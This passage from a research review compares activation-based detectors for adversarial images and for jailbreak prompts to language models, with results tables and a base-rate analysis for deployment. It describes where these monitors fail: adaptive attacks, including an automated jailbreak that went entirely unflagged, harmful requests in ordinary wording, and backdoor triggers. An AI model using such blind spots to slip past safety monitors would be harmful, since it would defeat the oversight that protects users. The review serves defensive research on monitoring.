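Suppose inputs labelled "dog" normally have 80% dogs and 20% cats among their neighbours at some layer. With k = 10 neighbours, an input that has 7 dogs and 3 cats gets T = 0.28, while one with 2 dogs and 8 cats gets T = 8.3.

The typical size of T differs between layers, so they convert it into the share of clean inputs with a deviation at least as large. They then combine these shares across layers. A small combined value means that the input is unusual for its label. They repeat the calculation for every other class and compute

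score = log(highest combined value for another class / combined value for the predicted class).

The score is high for an input that is unusual for a dog but typical for a cat, as an adversarial image made from a photograph of a cat would probably be. For off-distribution inputs, which needn't resemble any class, the score is just the value for the predicted class.

This score did better than five other detectors in almost all the tests with adversarial images, and it needed no examples of attacks. Unlike the locally linear residual, it needs labels for the stored data, but it might catch some on-manifold errors. If the neighbours of a tailless "8" are mostly eights at several layers but the classifier gives another label, the disagreement is visible even though the residual is small.

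*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neighbour search with clusters. Its method, MACS, compresses the activations at each chosen layer, assigns them to clusters, and uses the classes of the training images in those clusters to estimate the probability of each class. The estimates from all the layers form a map. The score is the similarity between an input's map and the average map of confidently and correctly classified training images with the same label.

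They tested it on CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network (VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Two of the attacks, BIM and PGD, make the network give a wrong label high probability. The settings used for the other two, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, make the wrong label only slightly more probable than the right one. The table compares MACS with the network's highest class probability and with feature squeezing, which checks whether simple filters change the network's output. The last two columns show the share of successful attacks caught when the threshold accepts 95% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly.

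| Network | Attack | Class probability, AUROC | Feature squeezing, AUROC | MACS, AUROC | Feature squeezing, caught | MACS, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | BIM | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 72% | 23% |
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 68% | 27% |
| VGG16 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 84% | 50% |
| VGG16 | DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 33% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | BIM | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 63% | 49% |
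| ViT-B/16 | PGD | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 52% | 47% |
| ViT-B/16 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 84% | 70% |
| ViT-B/16 | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 57% | 77% |

The class probability barely helps detect BIM and PGD, while MACS reaches an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on them, so the layers contain information that the final output lacks. MACS does worse on these two attacks than on the other two. This fits the neighbour counts, since an attack that continues well past the boundary probably makes more of the layers agree with the wrong label.

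MACS looks better by AUROC than by the share of attacks it catches. On the transformer, it has a higher AUROC than feature squeezing against BIM and PGD but catches fewer of these attacks at the chosen threshold. Its false alarm rate is also above 5%, because the threshold was set without the clean images that the network misclassifies. When those are included, MACS flags about 12% of clean images on VGG16 and 10% on the transformer, though flagging a misclassified image is often useful. Its main advantage over feature squeezing is speed. It adds between one and three times the network's own running time, while feature squeezing adds between 180 and 290 times.

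None of these scores is a locally linear residual. The most similar one that Capelli and colleagues tested is the Mahalanobis distance from an image's activations just before the class outputs to those of each class. Its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.57 on VGG16, and between 0.74 and 0.87 on the transformer. Versions that combined several layers usually did better, but they had to be trained on examples of attacks. On the transformer, one trained on three of the attacks detected PGD with an AUROC of 0.98 but Carlini–Wagner with only 0.57. A distance at one late layer can therefore be a poor detector of adversarial images, even when the network has amplified the perturbation.

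### Attackers who know the score

All four attacks in the MACS experiments target only the classifier. Detectors that do well against such attacks have often failed against attacks designed to evade them. Raghuram and colleagues did test their score against an attacker who knew the network and part of the detection method. It outperformed the other detectors in most of these tests, but the tests don't show how it would do against attacks the researchers didn't think of.

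Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust for a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. He proves that any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

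The new classifier first runs the original system on the altered image x̃. If the system gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the system rejects x̃, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̃ for one the system accepts and uses that image's label.

To prove this, suppose x̃ is within ε/2 of x. The search will find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̃ and the system accepts x. Whatever image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̃, and therefore within ε of x. The system is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the image, it labels it correctly.

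The search would take far too long for a real network, so the theorem isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Suppose a detector for CIFAR-10 is robust for 90% of images when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. The theorem then implies a classifier that is robust for 90% of images at 4/255. The best result at the time was about 79%. The classifier's extra computation probably wouldn't explain this gap, because researchers know of no way to gain robustness through computation alone. The evidence suggests that the limit is the amount of training data, which the construction doesn't increase. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

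Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any image within ε/2 of one it labels differently. This detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the alarm works, so it applies to residuals computed from pixels or activations and to checks across layers. For a pixel residual, the bound on small perturbations also shows that the detector adds no robustness for an image whose clean residual is too far below the threshold for the attack to set off the alarm.

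## Adversarial prompts and language-model activations

A detector first has to turn each prompt into a vector with a fixed number of coordinates, because a prompt, unlike a fixed-size image, can have any number of tokens. Comparing prompts token by token would also make little sense, because "please summarise this letter" and "I have a letter here, could you summarise it?" ask for the same thing with different words in different places. How the detector produces the vector affects which attacks it can detect. Most of the attacks that researchers study are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse.

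### From a prompt to a single point

A language model computes an activation for every token at every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, so a 200-token prompt produces about 26 million numbers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) treat a prompt's activations at each layer as a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. They keep every token's row, stack the tables of many prompts, and compress each layer's stack into a short list of numbers per prompt. They then train a classifier on labelled jailbreaks, so their detector can't be built from safe data alone.

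Keeping one vector per prompt is simpler. Averaging the activations over all tokens produces one, but can hide a short attack. Suppose a 480-token letter is followed by 20 tokens of adversarial gibberish, and each of those 20 activations is 1 unit away from where an ordinary token's would be, all in the same direction. The average over the 500 tokens then moves by only 0.04 units. Researchers more often use the last token's activation, which can depend on everything before it but may not retain the information needed to detect the attack.

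The last token can be that of the prompt or the reply. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use the prompt, so an alarm can stop the model before it writes anything. Chen and colleagues use the reply, which delays detection but also captures how the model responded. They count correct refusals of adversarial prompts as safe data, so their experiments treat failed attacks as normal inputs. Their results therefore concern harmful replies as much as adversarial prompts.

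The choice of layer can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues picked middle-to-late layers in advance, then tested other layers only on adversarial attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.956 at their chosen layer, 25, but 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.785 at layer 28. On Gemma 4 26B, it was only 0.828 at their chosen layer but 0.963 at layer 12. Differences in what the layers represent probably don't fully explain such a large drop between adjacent layers. The settings may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder for each layer but kept the other settings they had selected for the original layer.

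Typical activation sizes also differ between the six models by a factor of up to about 34. A residual of 5 could be large for one model and small for another, so each model needs its own threshold.

### Is a smooth manifold a fair assumption for text?

Robinson and colleagues tested the fixed vectors a model looks up for its tokens, before any context affects them. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a growing radius. The rate at which this count grows with the radius gives the local dimension. If the dimension changes abruptly at some radius, either the vectors don't form a manifold there or the manifold bends too sharply for the test.

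Only 33 to 68 tokens per model, or about one in a thousand, failed the test of the manifold hypothesis. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it sounds, because the test used a strict significance level and passing it doesn't show that the hypothesis holds. The estimated dimensions are a bigger concern, because they vary so much that the right number of neighbours for one token could be far too few for another. At small radii in Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter had 220 or more. The median was 48 at small radii but 6 at larger ones.

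Many of the failing tokens were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Others had several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues prove that context can't consistently resolve these irregularities. If the set of tokens is not a manifold, then the sequences of w − 1 tokens and the sequences of w tokens can't both form manifolds. They also give conditions under which almost any transformer, the type of network behind these models, carries the irregularities through to its output. By their estimates, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B meet the conditions, while GPT-2 and Llemma 7B meet them only when the dimensions are measured at larger radii. The argument is about typical networks, and they did not measure the activations of real prompts.

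The residual requires only that the data around a typical input be nearly flat and low-dimensional. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of low dimensionality. They grouped similar safe activations into clusters, described each activation by the sparse features most often active in its cluster, and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of each cluster's variance. The median over clusters ranged from 17.5 for GPT-oss 20B to 40.5 for Ministral 8B, in a space of 16,384 features. Points with no further structure could give the same counts, but this would matter little for the residual, because points that fill a flat region are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours.

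A dimension of 20 to 40 is still high for a method that relies on close neighbours. Under Saul and Roweis's guideline of about 2d neighbours, each point would need 35 to 81. Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors to about 165,000 activations per model. If that many points were spread uniformly at random through a 20-dimensional ball, the nearest to the centre would typically be 0.55 of the radius away, or 0.74 in 40 dimensions. Real activations are not spread so evenly, but an ordinary reply's neighbours may well be far enough away for curvature to dominate its residual.

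A single smooth manifold therefore describes token vectors poorly, and probably activations too. Low-dimensional patches seem to describe activations reasonably well, but the evidence doesn't show how flat the patches are.

### A large test that uses safe data

None of these studies computes the LLE residual of a prompt or a reply. The most similar score comes from LearnedMask-LoRA, one of two detectors that Chen and colleagues built. Like the LLE residual, this score measures the distance between an activation and a local reconstruction of it.

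The study used about 206,000 safe replies from each of six models. These included answers to mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, replies to everyday instructions, harmless examples from two of the test collections, and refusals of attacks. The detectors were fitted on four-fifths of the replies and tested on the rest.

LearnedMask-LoRA converts each activation into sparse autoencoder features and groups similar activations into clusters. For each cluster, it learns which features are needed to rebuild the safe activations there and switches off the rest. On four of the six models, it also fits a small correction to the autoencoder in each sufficiently large cluster. To score a new reply, it finds the nearest cluster, rebuilds the activation with that cluster's features, and measures the residual, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The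 main results use a whitened residual, which gives more weight to errors in directions where the residuals of safe data vary little.

LearnedMask-LoRA fixes its clusters and features in advance, so unlike LLE, it doesn't have to store activations or search them for each input's neighbours. LLE can perfectly reconstruct an input halfway between two clusters by averaging examples from both. LearnedMask-LoRA can't do this because it uses the features of only one cluster at a time.

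The unsafe test data came from BeaverTails (harmful requests), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks from eight algorithms). Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the TPR at 5% FPR, averaged over these three categories. The Gaussian mixture fits several overlapping Gaussian distributions to safe activations and scores an input by how improbable it is under them. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples.

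| Model | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896, 68.5% | 0.892, 45.8% | 0.881, 66.4% | 0.993, 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912, 45.0% | 0.913, 40.9% | 0.906, 38.1% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917, 58.1% | 0.914, 45.8% | 0.942, 63.9% | 0.993, 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919, 71.9% | 0.843, 42.1% | 0.925, 72.5% | 0.990, 94.8% |
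| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904, 64.2% | 0.901, 64.1% | 0.861, 62.4% | 0.983, 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794, 35.9% | 0.756, 26.4% | 0.780, 34.3% | 0.982, 87.6% |

On the five larger models, LearnedMask-LoRA has an average AUROC of 0.909, slightly above the Gaussian mixture at 0.903 and the Mahalanobis distance at 0.893. The Mahalanobis distance falls further behind in TPR, at 48% compared with 62% for LearnedMask-LoRA and 61% for the mixture. The mixture is also a local method, with 10 to 100 Gaussian components, but it works on raw activations without reconstructing them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from treating different regions of the safe data separately rather than from measuring a residual.

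The probe's average TPR is 94%, so the activations contain the information that the other methods miss. All six models were much less capable than the strongest models available by late 2026, and these results don't show whether newer models would be easier or harder to monitor.

The methods are fitted on safe data only, but Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which can't be calculated without unsafe examples. For instance, the per-cluster corrections raised AUROC by 0.096 on Llama 3 8B but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss 20B, so the team left them out for that model. Someone with no unsafe examples wouldn't know whether to include them. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because its safe replies came from the same sources as those used for fitting.

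Within a cluster, the features active in most unsafe replies were nearly the same as those active in most safe ones, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. The two kinds of reply differed mainly in how strongly these features were active. If the strengths also vary in this way among the safe neighbours, their affine hull extends in the same direction and the LLE residual would not reflect the difference. If the strengths are nearly constant among those neighbours, the difference is perpendicular to the hull and would increase the residual.

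### Unfamiliar but harmless, and harmful but familiar

Chen and colleagues then added harmless replies to the normal inputs from two sources absent from the detectors' training data, HellaSwag (a collection of everyday situations to complete) and a set of ordinary helpful conversations. They mainly report results for their other detector, FreqMask-KM, which keeps the features most often active in safe data and adds up how far each one is from its average in the nearest cluster. On the original test, its AUROC was between 0.856 and 0.937 for the larger models and 0.762 for the smallest. With the new replies included, it fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. LearnedMask-LoRA's AUROC with the new replies was between 0.308 and 0.476.

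The added harmless replies probably don't account for the whole fall. When the threshold is set on familiar safe data, adding harmless replies later can't change the share of unsafe replies that FreqMask-KM catches. But on Llama 3 8B that share was 45.7% in the original test and 13.7% in the second. A likely reason is that the second test pools all the unsafe replies instead of averaging over the three categories, so the largest category dominates the result.

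The false alarms are more direct evidence that the score measures unfamiliarity rather than harm. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe replies flagged 12% of the new harmless ones on GPT-oss 20B, 62% on Gemma 4 26B and 92% on Qwen2 1.5B.

A small amount of labelled data largely fixed the problem for these two sources. Chen and colleagues took 1% of the unsafe replies (about 3,100), 1% of the new harmless replies (about 540), and half of the held-out safe replies. They used these examples to fit a scale and an offset for the scores in each cluster. The AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990 for their two detectors. Using the same scale and offset for every cluster would not have changed the AUROC, because the ranking of the scores would have stayed the same.

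The correction works because unsafe replies and new harmless replies concentrate in different clusters. On each model, half of the unsafe replies fell in two to nine clusters, half of the new harmless ones fell in one to three, and the two groups of clusters never overlapped. But the harmless labelled examples came from the same two sources as the harmless test replies. Replies from a third source, such as legal letters or poetry, could fall into clusters where the correction raised the scores, so the high AUROCs don't show that the detector can handle other unfamiliar topics.

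Reconstruction error can also miss a harmful request in ordinary wording. If the request is worded identically to an honest question, the two have the same residual at every layer. Even when the wording differs, the harmful version may look more typical. On every model they tested, Chen and colleagues found clusters in which unsafe replies were closer to the average than safe ones. Their correction can reverse the score in such a cluster, but it needs labelled examples from that cluster.

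An attacker can also search for prompts that happen to look ordinary. In a test on 50 harmful requests, an automated attack succeeded on 49 with Llama 3 8B and 47 with Qwen2 1.5B. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the attack didn't take the detector into account. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that their method resists adaptive attackers, which is consistent with Tramèr's argument that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

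*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots activations of Llama 3.1 8B for seven families of jailbreak and several sets of harmless prompts, using the three principal components with the most variance. The families occupied different regions, and some of them overlapped with harmless prompts, including prompts that only sound dangerous. The paper uses this result to motivate a defence that needs no fixed target and adjusts how much one layer changes the activations while the model is writing. The defence doesn't flag inputs.

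A residual models only the safe data, so jailbreaks don't have to share a region for it to detect them. The overlap would be a problem if it persisted in the full space, but a three-dimensional plot can't show whether it does. Two groups that overlap in the three directions of greatest variance may still be far apart in one of the thousands of other directions, where a residual mostly measures displacement. Dang and colleagues likewise caution that their plots don't show whether the full space has a shared safety direction.

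### Following the neighbours through the layers

Zhang and colleagues look at how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. Their method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 openly malicious prompts at every layer. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from a new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 45.5 if 40 malicious prompts are closer than any harmless one. The method then applies a standard anomaly detector, fitted to harmless prompts, to the sequence of averages.

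In Zhang and colleagues' examples, harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts in every layer. Jailbreaks move closer to the malicious prompts in the middle layers, then back towards the harmless ones in the later layers, where the model is preparing a compliant response. This resembles the adversarial images whose neighbours change class between layers of a classifier. It also suggests that the residual at a single late layer could be small for a successful jailbreak, because its neighbours there are harmless prompts that reconstruct it well.

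Across ten attacks on four models, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.940 and ranked first among eight detectors in 31 of the 40 attack-model pairs. It was fitted without jailbreaks but used 800 malicious prompts, so it did not rely on safe data alone. Its score is a pattern of ranks rather than a distance or a residual.

The method did well on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of the jailbreaks from one attack, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of the alarming-sounding ones. But 200 of the 800 stored harmless prompts were of this kind and came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the 2% doesn't show how the method would do on an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt, which is where Chen and colleagues' detectors had trouble. Still, the stored examples don't fully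 explain the method's results. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the training data of seven other detectors, false alarms on them fell, but most of those detectors also caught fewer jailbreaks.

They also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to imitate the neighbourhoods of harmless prompts. On Llama 2 7B, at most 19% of these attempts both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection, compared with an average of 60% for four other detectors facing attacks tailored to them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the score depends on ranks, which change in jumps, so the attackers had to optimise a smooth substitute for it. A better substitute or a different kind of search might succeed more often.

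Ranks also ignore how far away a neighbour is, a weakness that *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied in image classifiers. The paper aimed to detect backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has taught a network to associate with a chosen label by tampering with its training data. An earlier method, TED, ranks clean examples at each layer by their distance from the input's activation, and records the rank of the nearest one with the predicted label. Suppose the network labels an image "truck", and the nearest clean activation is also a truck. That truck ranks first, so TED detects nothing unusual, even if the truck is 30 units away and the clean trucks are within 4 units of each other.

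TED++ puts a tube around the clean activations of each class, with a radius based on the distances between nearby clean examples. If the closest clean example with the predicted label is farther from the input than this radius, the input gets the worst possible rank at that layer. The final score is a PCA residual computed on ranks rather than activations. It measures how far the input's sequence of ranks across layers lies from a plane fitted to the sequences of clean inputs.

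With five clean images per class from CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over nine attacks rose from 0.830 for TED to 0.967 for TED++. With only two per class, it rose from 0.692 to 0.946. However, with five images per class, TED++ did worse than TED on two of the nine attacks, and on one of them the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.921. The tube has much the same effect as a cap on neighbour distance. Such a cap also catches a point in the middle of a wide gap, which the LLE residual misses. All the experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well a tube would work for language models.

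Manifold Trajectory Kinetics could have the same problem as TED, since a prompt far from all 1,600 stored prompts may still have harmless ones as its nearest neighbours at every layer. A limit on distance would catch such a prompt, but would probably also flag more harmless prompts on new topics.

### A million prompts a day

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and sets its detector's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. If the detector catches 72% of the attacks, as LearnedMask-LoRA does for unsafe replies from GPT-oss 20B, it raises 72 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 695 is real. At 30 seconds per alarm, checking them all would take 417 hours of work a day, and the detector would still miss 28 attacks.

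Catching more attacks hardly changes this. If a detector caught 95 of the 100, about as many as the supervised probe does, only about one in 527 of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real while catching 72 attacks, the service would need a false alarm rate of about 0.007%. Chen and colleagues held out about 41,000 safe replies per model, and only three of these would exceed the threshold at that rate. Setting such a strict threshold reliably would take far more clean data, and the threshold would also catch fewer attacks than the 5% one does.

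Unfamiliar traffic can increase false alarms further. If a tenth of the harmless prompts came from a new source and the detector flagged 62% of them, as FreqMask-KM did on Gemma 4 26B, false alarms would rise from about 50,000 to 107,000 a day. Traffic could change this suddenly if, for example, a school district signed up.

A service could still use the score to choose which prompts to send to a slower check that uses more compute. Suppose a second detector dismisses 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. That leaves about 500 false alarms and 65 real ones, so roughly one alarm in nine is real. The second detector has to test for something other than unfamiliarity, such as whether the reply would help someone cause harm. Otherwise it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first and dismiss far fewer of the false alarms.
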